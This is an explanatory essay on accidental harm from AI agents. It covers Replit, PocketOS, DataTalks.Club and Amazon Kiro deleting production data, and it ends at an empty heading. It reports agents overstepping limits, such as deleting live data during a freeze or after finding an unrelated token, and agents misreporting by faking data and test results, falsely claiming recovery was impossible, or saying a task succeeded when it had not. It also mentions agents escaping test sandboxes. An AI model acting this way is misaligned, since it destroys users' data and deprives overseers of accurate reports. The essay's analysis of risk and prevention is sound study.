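# Whether unreliable AI agents create risk through accidents rather than competence

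## What happened when AI agents deleted data by accident

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, such as by running commands, changing files or sending messages. People now use agents to write software, look after servers and clean up data, and agents still get some of this work badly wrong. Some observers find these failures reassuring because they think a system that bungles ordinary jobs can't do serious harm. The usual reply is that an unreliable agent with access to real systems does harm through its mistakes, and people who make this argument tend to cite a handful of accidents in which an agent deleted somebody's data.

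An agent's capability is what it can do when it succeeds. Its reliability is how consistently and predictably it performs, and how bad its failures are. An agent that builds a working website and then deletes the customer list is capable but very unreliable. An accident is harm that no user, developer or attacker intended.

Most of the well-known accidents involve a production database, which holds the live data that a working service depends on. Developers normally test changes on a separate copy, in a development or staging environment, where mistakes do little harm. Permissions should keep a program away from the live data. A server carries out any command covered by a valid credential, such as a token (a long string of characters that works like a password), whether a person, a script or an agent sent it. The damage an agent can do in one step therefore depends heavily on which credentials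 it can reach. It also depends on whether the step is an irreversible action (one that cannot be undone), such as deleting the only copy of a file.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community and events business for people who build software companies. In July 2025 he tried to build an app for it on Replit, a platform where an agent writes software from a user's plain-language description. According to The Stack, the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin posted about the trial as he went, and at first he was delighted. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes a 17 July post in which he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, after running up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days.

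The agent caused problems well before it deleted the database. Gil recounts in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by the fourth day it was overwriting the app unasked, generating fake reports and adding nonexistent people to the database. Lemkin complained that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day", covering up bugs with fake data and misreporting test results. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* dates that complaint to 17 July, the day before the deletion.

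By then, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing. Many software teams enforce a freeze with a technical lock, but Lemkin's consisted only of written instructions to the agent, in the chat and in a file of directions, to get explicit permission before any further change. His company, SaaStr, counted eleven warnings in capital letters and wrote that Replit's design offered no way to enforce a freeze.

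On Friday 18 July Lemkin reported that the database was gone. The agent had run what Hackaday (2025) described as a database "push" command, which wiped records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The preview and live versions of the app shared one database, so the agent's development work took place directly on the live data. SaaStr, which had not known about the shared database, named it as the biggest cause.

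When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. This was false. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and on 19 July he posted that it had worked. The Stack pointed out that rollbacks cover database changes, according to Replit's own quick-start guide. SaaStr attributed the error to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. SFist (2025) reported that Replit attributed it to "hallucination", the field's word for fluent but untrue output. Some coverage repeated the agent's mistake as fact, including Hackaday, which reported that Replit had no rollback and that everything was lost.

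Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem. According to Fortune, he also announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks, and a planning-only mode in which users can talk to the agent without exposing their code to it. SaaStr welcomed these changes but noted that a planning mode still does not enforce a freeze. Replit's current documentation, *Data recovery*, still describes two separate databases, each with its own recovery method.

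Sources differ on how serious the loss was. The Stack called "production" a grand word for a project that Lemkin had put together quickly to test the tool, while SaaStr described the contents as live business data. Lemkin recovered the data within about a day.

Dated accounts show that Lemkin was complaining about invented people and fake reports days before the deletion, although popular retellings place the fake data after it. The headline of Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) lists the deletion, then the fake users, then lies to cover the tool's tracks, so a reader would naturally conclude that the agent invented people to hide the loss. The figure of 4,000 fictional people comes from a video Lemkin posted after the deletion, and no account gives the day on which the agent created them. Filling gaps with made-up data so that an app appears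 to work is a serious fault, but a different one from concealing a deletion. Of the agent's fabrications and false statements, only the one about rollback clearly came after the loss.

### Why "I panicked" is not evidence of a motive

The most quoted detail of the Replit case is the agent's explanation that it had seen empty query results and "panicked instead of thinking". Many reports treated this as a confession.

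A language model produces text by continuing the text it is given, which in this case contained a record of the commands, the broken instructions and a furious user's questions. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reproduces one of them: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" Lemkin also had the agent rate the severity of its conduct on a 100-point scale, and it gave 95. Before he discovered the deletion, he had already made it write what Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, calls a grovelling apology letter for its earlier behaviour. Human writing is full of apologies for disasters at work, and the people apologising often write that they panicked. A model continuing this conversation would be expected to reply as the agent did, whatever had actually led to the command.

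Asking the agent again would not establish its motive. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) explains that a model can give different answers about itself to identical prompts because chance plays a part in generating the text. This agent was also wrong on points that people could check. It said the data was unrecoverable when a rollback would restore it, and it said "months of work" had been lost on an app that Lemkin had been building for nine days at most. The parts of its account that match the record, such as the command and the instruction it broke, are useful, but the only evidence for the motive is the account itself.

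### PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, in the staging environment. He published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, online within two days, before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered. According to Crane, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used a token it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave full authority over the account, including deletion. The agent sent a single command, Railway's system required no confirmation, and the production database was gone nine seconds later. The volume's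 backups were also lost because Railway stored them on the same volume.

The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental desks to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the data, as Crane posted on 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* described the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, stated more firmly that the customer was running again with all its data. Railway had kept separate disaster backups off-site. The old command path that the agent used had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and it also skipped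 the 48-hour grace period that already applied to deletions made through Railway's website. Railway has since extended the grace period to that path. Crane wrote that Railway offers no way to narrow what a token can do, but Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed and that the steps for creating a token failed to make the choice obvious.

Crane, too, asked the agent why it had deleted the data, and published the answer as a written confession. The agent quoted its safety rules, said it had broken each one, and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That guess may well be what went wrong. But the agent already had the rules in its instructions and could easily generate an account of how it had broken them after the fact, so the caution about Replit applies here too.

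Two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev had lost the platform behind DataTalks.Club, a set of free courses in data engineering. He published a timeline, so the sequence of events is unusually clear. Grigorev manages his servers with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a list of what it has built in a "state file". In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his newsletter alexeyondata, he explains that he had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. On the evening of 26 February, he had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deploy a different website. Terraform had no state file, so it treated the existing servers as absent and began building duplicates. Grigorev noticed, stopped it, and told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.

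Meanwhile, Grigorev copied over the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it, intending it only for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the new state file with the old one, so Terraform's list now described the real course platform. The agent then said it would stop deleting items one at a time and run Terraform's "destroy" command, which would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev read this, thought it logical and let it run. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic snapshots, along with two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours later, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

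Fortune (2026) traced the loss to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop". That is partly right, but the missing file alone produced only some unwanted duplicates. The loss required the old file to arrive during a clean-up. Grigorev blamed himself. He also recorded that the agent had earlier advised him to keep the two projects separate, advice he overruled to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

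Similar reports have continued through 2026, on thinner evidence:

- In July a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal project's live database, and the agent passed it to a tool as a disposable copy, resetting all 22 tables; most of the data was recoverable, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, whose source is a Reddit post.
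- In September another developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, a story for which TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.
- In October the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, from unnamed sources, that an agent had erased the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere.

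The cause of the Swedish deletion is disputed and has not yet been established. Tom's Hardware reported in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. TV4's programme director said that the big problem was the failed backup and that the raw footage survives, so the producers can edit the season again. Landymore (2026) observes in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that her denial that an agent acted independently does not rule out AI involvement.

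### Four causes of dangerous actions

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes a step towards it that goes beyond what the user authorised. An agent may also make an honest mistake about what its action will affect, for example by taking a live system for a test copy. It may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, which is called prompt injection. Finally, it may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this kind of misalignment in practice.

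Examples from the company's internal incident log show how ordinary the first two are. Someone asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project, and the agent issued a delete command for branches on the shared server. Someone else typed "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name on a computing cluster. Another agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. The log is undated, so it is unclear which of those two incidents happened first.

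PocketOS belongs mainly under overeager behaviour, because nobody had asked for a deletion or offered the agent the token. If the agent did mistake the volume for a staging one, it also made an honest mistake, and the harm required both the mistake and the overeager action. Grigorev's case is closer to a pure honest mistake, since he had asked for a deletion and watched the agent choose its method, and both were wrong about what the command would affect. The Opus 5 case looks like another honest mistake. The Replit case is harder to classify. Running the command during a freeze plainly exceeded what Lemkin had authorised, but only the agent's own account supports the claim that it also believed the database was already empty.

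The boundary between overeagerness and mistakes is blurry even in Anthropic's classification. The company classifies the deletion of remote branches "from a misinterpreted instruction" as overeagerness, but misinterpreting an instruction could just as easily be called a mistake.

No published account of these cases mentions instructions from an attacker, and none gives good grounds for suspecting misalignment. Lemkin came close to alleging it when he said in a video that the agent "finally admitted it lied on purpose", but that admission deserves the same weight as the agent's claim that it panicked. Overeagerness and error explain everything in the public record, though the record is too thin to strictly rule out a hidden goal.

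### What case reports can show

One well-documented accident is enough to prove that a kind of failure can happen. At PocketOS, a leading model issued a destructive command despite written rules against doing so, and took down the business for a weekend. Drawing broader conclusions from the reports requires care.

Most accounts of these incidents come from the person who lost the data, often within hours. Crane was already consulting lawyers when he wrote his, and Railway had a reputation to protect when it replied. Grigorev's account is probably the most trustworthy, since it goes against his own interest. First accounts also keep circulating after they are corrected. For example, the PocketOS entry in an international incident monitor, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, has AI-generated text that lists "significant data loss" and does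 not mention the recovery.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) draw on the study of accidents in fields such as aviation to describe three kinds of information an investigator would want. Activity logs would hold the full prompts, the model's written reasoning, everything the agent read and every command it issued, with times. System documentation would identify the exact model version, its settings and any recent changes to the software around it. Tool information would cover what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it, and the tool's state before and afterwards. They advise some care with the written reasoning, because it does not always reflect how a model arrived at an action.

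By that standard, the public record is incomplete. For PocketOS, it contains the command, the token's scope, the name of the model and an explanation written afterwards. It lacks the transcript leading up to the command, which could show whether the agent checked which environment the volume belonged to. For Replit, The Stack noted that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Ezell and colleagues found that the large public databases of AI incidents draw on news articles and voluntary reports and lack all three kinds of information.

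These cases don't show how often agents delete data by accident. News outlets are more likely to report a nine-second deletion followed by a confession than an agent that asked before deleting anything. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells data security, and estimating the likelihood of an accident also requires knowing how many times agents had similar access and did no harm. For the same reason, the fact that every case here with a known model involved a Claude model is only weak evidence that Claude models are more prone to accidents. The cases also leave out near misses. Aviation and medicine collect these systematically, but near misses involving agents are mostly recorded in company logs like Anthropic's, and outsiders see only a few selected examples.

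## The argument that unreliable agents are dangerous because they are unreliable

These accidents have led people to argue that an agent can do serious harm without being smarter than people or having a hostile goal. People deploy agents because the agents succeed often enough to be useful, and to do useful work, an agent needs access to real files, accounts and servers. It will sometimes make mistakes there that its user did not foresee, and some of those mistakes will destroy things that nobody can restore. This argument does not depend on how often agents have deleted data so far.

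Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, gave one of the clearest early versions of this argument in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, published in March 2023. He was worried about "MAI risk", his term for the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed. He argued that the critical variable is power rather than intelligence, and that power is often a matter of access. As an example, he wrote that an idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

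### Why people give unreliable agents access

People who find failure reassuring have a point about very bad agents, because an agent that nearly always failed would lose its users before it did much damage. AutoGPT, a 2023 program that gave a language model access to the internet and let it write code, got stuck in loops and made things up. Marcus recalls in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once* that people lost patience with it within weeks.

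OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, worked well enough that its use spread. Krebs on Security (2026) observed that it is most useful when it can run programs and has complete access to the user's digital life, including the inbox and calendar. A cautious user who withholds that access gets a worse assistant. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel, half-joking, told Marcus that it was "basically just AutoGPT with more access and worse consequences".

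The argument applies best to agents that are reliable enough for people to trust them with something valuable but not reliable enough to deserve that trust. People also act on their beliefs about an agent, which can be wrong. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expected competitive pressure to make this worse. An organisation that fears falling behind may deploy a flawed system early and cut corners on testing and training. Their brief predates today's agents and is mostly about machine learning in settings such as power plants, vehicles and hospitals, but the incentive is the same.

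### Errors that users do not foresee

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when something ordinary goes wrong. The researchers gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or fetching a web page, and simulated a missing file, a page error or a lack of permission. No attacker was involved. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, the agent took at least one action that the researchers rated medium or high risk, such as searching through unrelated private files or getting around an access control. In half of those runs, the agent did not tell the user.

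In the strangest example, from a trial run, the agent was told to open a text file on a researcher's website, but there was no file at that address. The agent guessed at other addresses, found the researcher's account on the code-sharing site GitHub, and downloaded and read every text file there. One contained a well-known set of AI safety tests, including requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the OpenAI account the agent was using. The incident eventually reached the university administration and campus security, an outcome few users would expect from a request to open a text file.

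The researchers put an obstacle in every run behind the 65% figure, so it does not measure how often agents fail at ordinary work. Much of the behaviour they counted, such as excessive searching, destroys nothing. But obstacles such as missing files and refused permissions are common, and the PocketOS deletion started with one, a credential mismatch.

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong, as Marcus (2025) points out in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting 100 steps in a row right and about a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong.

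Both sides of the debate can cite the 63% failure rate. A cyberattack that needs 100 correct steps would fail 63% of the time, so unreliability reduces the risk from attacks. But an accident may need only one wrong step, and the agent takes at least one in 63% of tasks of that length. Most wrong steps do no damage, however, and agents correct many of their own errors.

In an August 2026 interview, Brangham and Norris's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, Marcus said that AI systems were getting stronger and that people had added loops that make them try again until they get things right. These loops can rescue a plan that failed the first time, so as retrying improves, an agent's failures become weaker evidence about whether it could carry out a complicated attack. But retrying can't undo an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

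The interview was about hundreds of OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI platform. The hack took skill, so it is weak evidence that incompetence makes agents dangerous. Marcus still called the agents "fundamentally not actually that smart", but he put much of the blame on OpenAI for failing to contain and monitor them.

### Expected harm

The argument has a simple quantitative form:

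expected harm = number of tasks × chance of a damaging error × chance that nobody catches or undoes it × size of the loss

In a hypothetical example, agents carry out a million tasks a day, and one task in 1,000 includes a damaging error, so they make 1,000 damaging errors a day. People catch or undo most of them, but one in 20 is unrecoverable, which leaves 50 permanent losses a day. If the average loss is $2,000, the expected harm is $100,000 a day.

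Now suppose that damaging errors become ten times rarer while use grows twentyfold. Agents carry out 20 million tasks a day, one in 10,000 includes a damaging error, and one in 20 of those errors is unrecoverable. That makes 100 losses a day, twice as many as before. Total losses rise whenever use grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls, as long as the other two terms stay the same.

The risk per task has nevertheless fallen, from 50 losses per million tasks to five. A company deciding whether to use an agent should care mostly about that number and the value of the agent's work. An insurer or a regulator has more reason to care about total losses, which can rise even as agents get safer.

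But the other two terms probably won't stay the same. Arnold and Toner describe how people watch an automated system less closely once it seems to work. If rarer errors made users so careless that one damaging error in ten became permanent, the second example would have 200 losses a day. People may also trust a better agent with more valuable things, which would make each loss larger.

The formula is also too simple because it counts every loss as either permanent or harmless. PocketOS got its data back, but only after 30 hours of chaos at the company, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

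### Agents that report success when they have failed

Whether someone can undo an error often depends on how soon they notice it. Yesterday's backup will restore a file that an agent deleted this morning. If nobody notices for three months, newer backups may have replaced every copy that still contained the file. An agent that wrongly reports success can therefore make a recoverable error permanent.

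*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) documented false reports of this kind. They gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat server and the ability to run any command, then invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. In the best-known case, a researcher who did not own the agent told it a secret and pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then found the email still in the online mailbox.

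That failure came after sustained pressure from someone who was testing the agent, as did most of the failures in the study. At least two happened without any such pressure:

- An agent with instructions to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop.
- An agent published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. A researcher later exploited this to extract concessions from it, but the original post was the agent's own mistake.

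A researcher trying to cause an endless loop asked an agent to keep updating a file and to monitor it for changes. The agent started two background programs that would run forever, announced that the setup was complete and moved on. The researcher intended to cause trouble, but the request was harmless in itself, and an ordinary user could have made a similar one.

Neither of the two unprovoked failures involved a false claim of success. The agents studied by Jha and colleagues left half of their unsafe behaviour out of their reports, which is better evidence that agents can stay silent about failures when nobody is attacking them. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often failures occur, and their setup went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let several people control one agent. They were also surprised to find that the agents rarely acted on their own initiative and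 usually asked for detailed instructions.

Agents can also be wrong about whether damage is repairable. Vanlightly's *Remediation* discusses the Replit case, in which Lemkin recovered his data only by ignoring the agent's advice. It also describes a case in which Google's Gemini command-line agent deleted a user's files and could not restore them.

### How small faults combine

The classic account of how small faults produce large accidents is the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote partly in response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow was interested in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the operators do not expect and may not understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. According to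 *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), Perrow's theory holds that any such system will eventually produce accidents if it is large enough, and giving AI a broader role makes a system harder to understand.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that an accident can happen even when every component works to its specification. PocketOS comes close to this. The agent made a bad decision, but the token, the server and the backups all worked as designed. The token's unexpected power to delete storage is the sort of hidden connection Perrow had in mind, and nobody had time to intervene in nine seconds.

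PocketOS is weaker evidence for Perrow's more pessimistic claim, that some accidents are unavoidable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that Perrow attributed the Bhopal chemical leak, the Challenger explosion and Chernobyl to serious managerial failures, rather than treating them as unavoidable. A token with excessive permissions and backups stored beside the original data look more like those failures, because somebody could have fixed them beforehand. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) recounts how Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others challenged the pessimistic claim directly by studying how organisations that run dangerous technology avoid accidents.

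Perrow's work also suggests caution with the expected-harm formula. Kroll and colleagues cite his warning about engineers who multiply the failure rates of separate components, get a tiny number and ignore the risk. If an agent wrongly deletes a database once in 1,000 tasks and backups fail one time in 20, multiplying the two gives one permanent loss in 20,000 tasks, but only if the failures are unrelated. At PocketOS, the same command deleted the database and its ordinary backups, so the backups' usual failure rate was irrelevant. The formula's third term has to be the chance that nobody can undo this particular error once it has happened.

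### From many small losses to a catastrophe

Fifty lost databases a day would be expensive and miserable for their owners, but it would not be a catastrophe for society. For that, either an agent would have to make an error in a critical system, where one mistake can do enormous damage, or many agents would have to make the same error at once.

Expected harm is an average, so it doesn't show whether errors are scattered or simultaneous. In the first example above, a million daily tasks produced 1,000 damaging errors a day. If those errors are independent, the number will be about the same every day. But if all the agents share a flaw that does nothing on 999 days and ruins every task on the thousandth, the average is still 1,000 errors a day, while all million errors happen on one day. Amazon needed 24 hours to restore one customer's database after the DataTalks.Club deletion. A hosting company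 probably could not do the same for many thousands of customers at once.

Arnold and Toner illustrate both routes with fictional scenarios. In one, a company updates all its driverless taxis to brake when they detect a face nearby. The taxis then brake for a singer's face on bus advertisements, causing thousands of collisions. In the other, an American missile defence system mistakes a glare on the horizon for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese commanders believe they are under attack and retaliate. In both stories, a simple perceptual error is enough to cause the harm, and the system has no goal beyond the one its designers gave it.

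Agents could plausibly share errors too, because many run on the same few models. A major internet outage might trigger such errors, since many agents would encounter missing pages and failed connections at the same time. Jha and colleagues saw unsafe reactions to such obstacles in every combination of agent and model they tested. The possibility of simultaneous errors is still speculative, because the agents would be working on different tasks with different permissions, and none of the accidental deletions described earlier spread in this way.

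The critical-system route depends on people connecting unreliable agents to systems like weapons or power grids. The premise that people deploy whatever succeeds often enough is weakest here, because a success rate that is good enough for writing software is not good enough for launching missiles. Arnold and Toner expected a few sensitive sectors to stay "walled off" for some time, though not forever.

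Marcus does not take the accident argument as far as human extinction. The worst outcomes in his 2023 essay, such as nuclear war or a deliberately spread pathogen, involve terrorists using AI, so they are cases of misuse rather than accident. In June 2023 he told an interviewer that he was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now", and described the risks of poorly controlled AI as "maybe not literally existential" (Taipei Times, 2023). In 2025 he wrote that accumulated errors sometimes lead to "catastrophe", but the blunders he mentioned were deleted databases and fictitious calendar entries. His main worry about OpenClaw in 2026 was that attackers would take control of it.

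In a more pessimistic version of the argument, hype could convince governments and companies that mediocre AI is as good as human experts. They might then replace the experts and lose the people best able to notice the AI's mistakes. This could happen even if the AI had no bad goals, and even while it was improving, provided that confidence in it grew faster than its abilities. But institutions would have to keep making the same misjudgement despite visible failures, and voters, customers and courts would have to let them. Bad buildings, plane crashes and blackouts attract attention, and a public that already distrusts technology companies would probably demand restrictions long before society collapsed.

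## The argument that such accidents are limited and preventable

Someone can accept that unreliable agents cause accidents and still think the danger is modest. On this view, engineers already know how to prevent most of the damage, few agent actions could cause lasting harm, and losing a database is very different from losing control of an AI system.

### Whether better permissions and backups would solve the problem

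In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, 2026). Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers operating them, and that the engineers didn't get the second person's approval that such changes normally need. One senior employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

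Amazon replied the next day in a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, blaming user error, specifically a misconfigured role. In cloud computing, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon argued that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool or with manual work. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it.

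The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon called the interruption brief, but it gave no duration and did not deny that the agent chose to delete the environment. The accounts differ most over the earlier outage. In its post, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", yet the Financial Times quotes the company attributing "both instances" to user error and adding that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if the second incident affected only internal systems.

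Amazon's argument is good advice on prevention. An agent without permission to delete an environment can't delete it, however badly it reasons. A separate live database would have protected Lemkin's data from the Replit agent, and a narrower token would have protected PocketOS. These measures are much older than AI agents, and none requires a more reliable model. After the December incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

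The argument doesn't fully explain the cause. The misconfigured role explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it tried to. An engineer with the same excessive permissions could have done the same thing, as Amazon said, but might have been much less likely to. Amazon told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither of its statements includes the figures that would settle the question.

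Anthropic has given a similar explanation for more serious events. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better. Here too, the misconfiguration explains how the models could reach outside systems, but not why they behaved as they did once they had access.

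People can just as easily blame AI too quickly. Within about a week in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose network failure led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix and said that neither AI nor agents caused it.

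The clearest connection to AI that week came from AI tools that had worked well. They had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that powers websites around the world, and organisations rushed to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said this patching had caused the NSA's outage, although the agency mentioned only routine maintenance. Large systems evidently fail badly even when no agent is operating them, so a list of agent accidents shows little without a comparable list of accidents that involved no agent.

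There are still reasons to expect agents to have more trouble with weak permissions than people do, one of which is that agents can issue far more commands. Suppose that one command in 100,000 triggers a hidden weakness. A team that types 200 commands a day will trigger it about once every 500 days. If the team's agents issue 20,000 commands a day, they will trigger it about once every five days, even if their commands are just as sensible as the ones people typed.

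Agents also search for credentials that employees would leave alone. An employee who gets a login error will usually ask a colleague for help, so a token with too much authority can sit harmlessly in an unrelated file for years. The PocketOS agent looked for a token instead, found one, and completed its deletion before anyone could object. Permissions that were acceptable when only a company's staff used them may therefore be too loose for its agents.

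Agents cannot always repair what they break, as the Gemini, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases showed. The obvious remedy is to keep backups where an agent can't touch them. That is ordinary engineering, like the fixes Amazon listed, so the need for it doesn't refute the argument that such accidents are limited and preventable.

The argument doesn't establish that people will apply the fixes. AWS sells cloud infrastructure and access controls to other companies, yet it gave an engineer broader permissions than it intended on one of its own production systems. A small firm with no security staff will probably do worse. Its owner may not learn that a token can delete storage, or that the backups share a disk with the original, until an agent deletes the data.

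### How many agent actions could do lasting harm

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the best data on the everyday behaviour of agents. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which customers' own software uses to connect to Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude classify each call from its context.

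They found that 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

These numbers support the view that most agent activity is harmless or recoverable. The 0.8% figure covers irreversible actions, whether or not they were mistakes. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which is usually what the user wanted. Many of the riskiest-looking calls also seemed to come from security tests rather than real work.

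The 0.8% may still understate the risk, because it is a share of individual actions and people give agents whole tasks. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992^100). They probably cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers, so the share of tasks that include one is likely lower. But the sample over-represents long jobs with many repeated steps, where dozens of harmless file edits can make one dangerous deletion look like a tiny fraction of the agent's work.

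Whether an action is reversible can also depend on facts that don't appear in the tool call. A deleted storage volume can be recovered if a backup exists elsewhere, but a model judging only the command and the surrounding conversation could easily miss a case like PocketOS, where the deletion also removed the ordinary backups.

The figure for human involvement is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes labeled work as involving a human when it did not. Anthropic checked the classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it labeled work as having no human involved. However, the researchers could not see every safeguard, and some customers may review an agent's work at a later stage the data does not cover.

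The same study gives reasons to expect that people will supervise agents less as they get used to them. In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. On the public API, humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones.

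Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so some of the caution comes from the agent itself.

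People watching an agent can stop it when it spends ten minutes building the wrong thing, but they will often be too late to stop a deletion that takes a few seconds. The reasons people gave Claude for interrupting it also do not suggest that they were mostly preventing disasters. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17%.

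Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Mistakes in software are unusually easy to catch and undo, because developers can run code to see whether it works and they routinely keep earlier versions. A wrong payment or a mistake in a patient's treatment may be harder to notice and impossible to reverse. Anthropic expects both riskier and more autonomous uses to become more common as agents spread to other fields, so a reassuring average from early 2026 may not last. Even if it does, the expected-harm formula multiplies it by a growing number of tasks.

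### Whether people or software can catch the dangerous action

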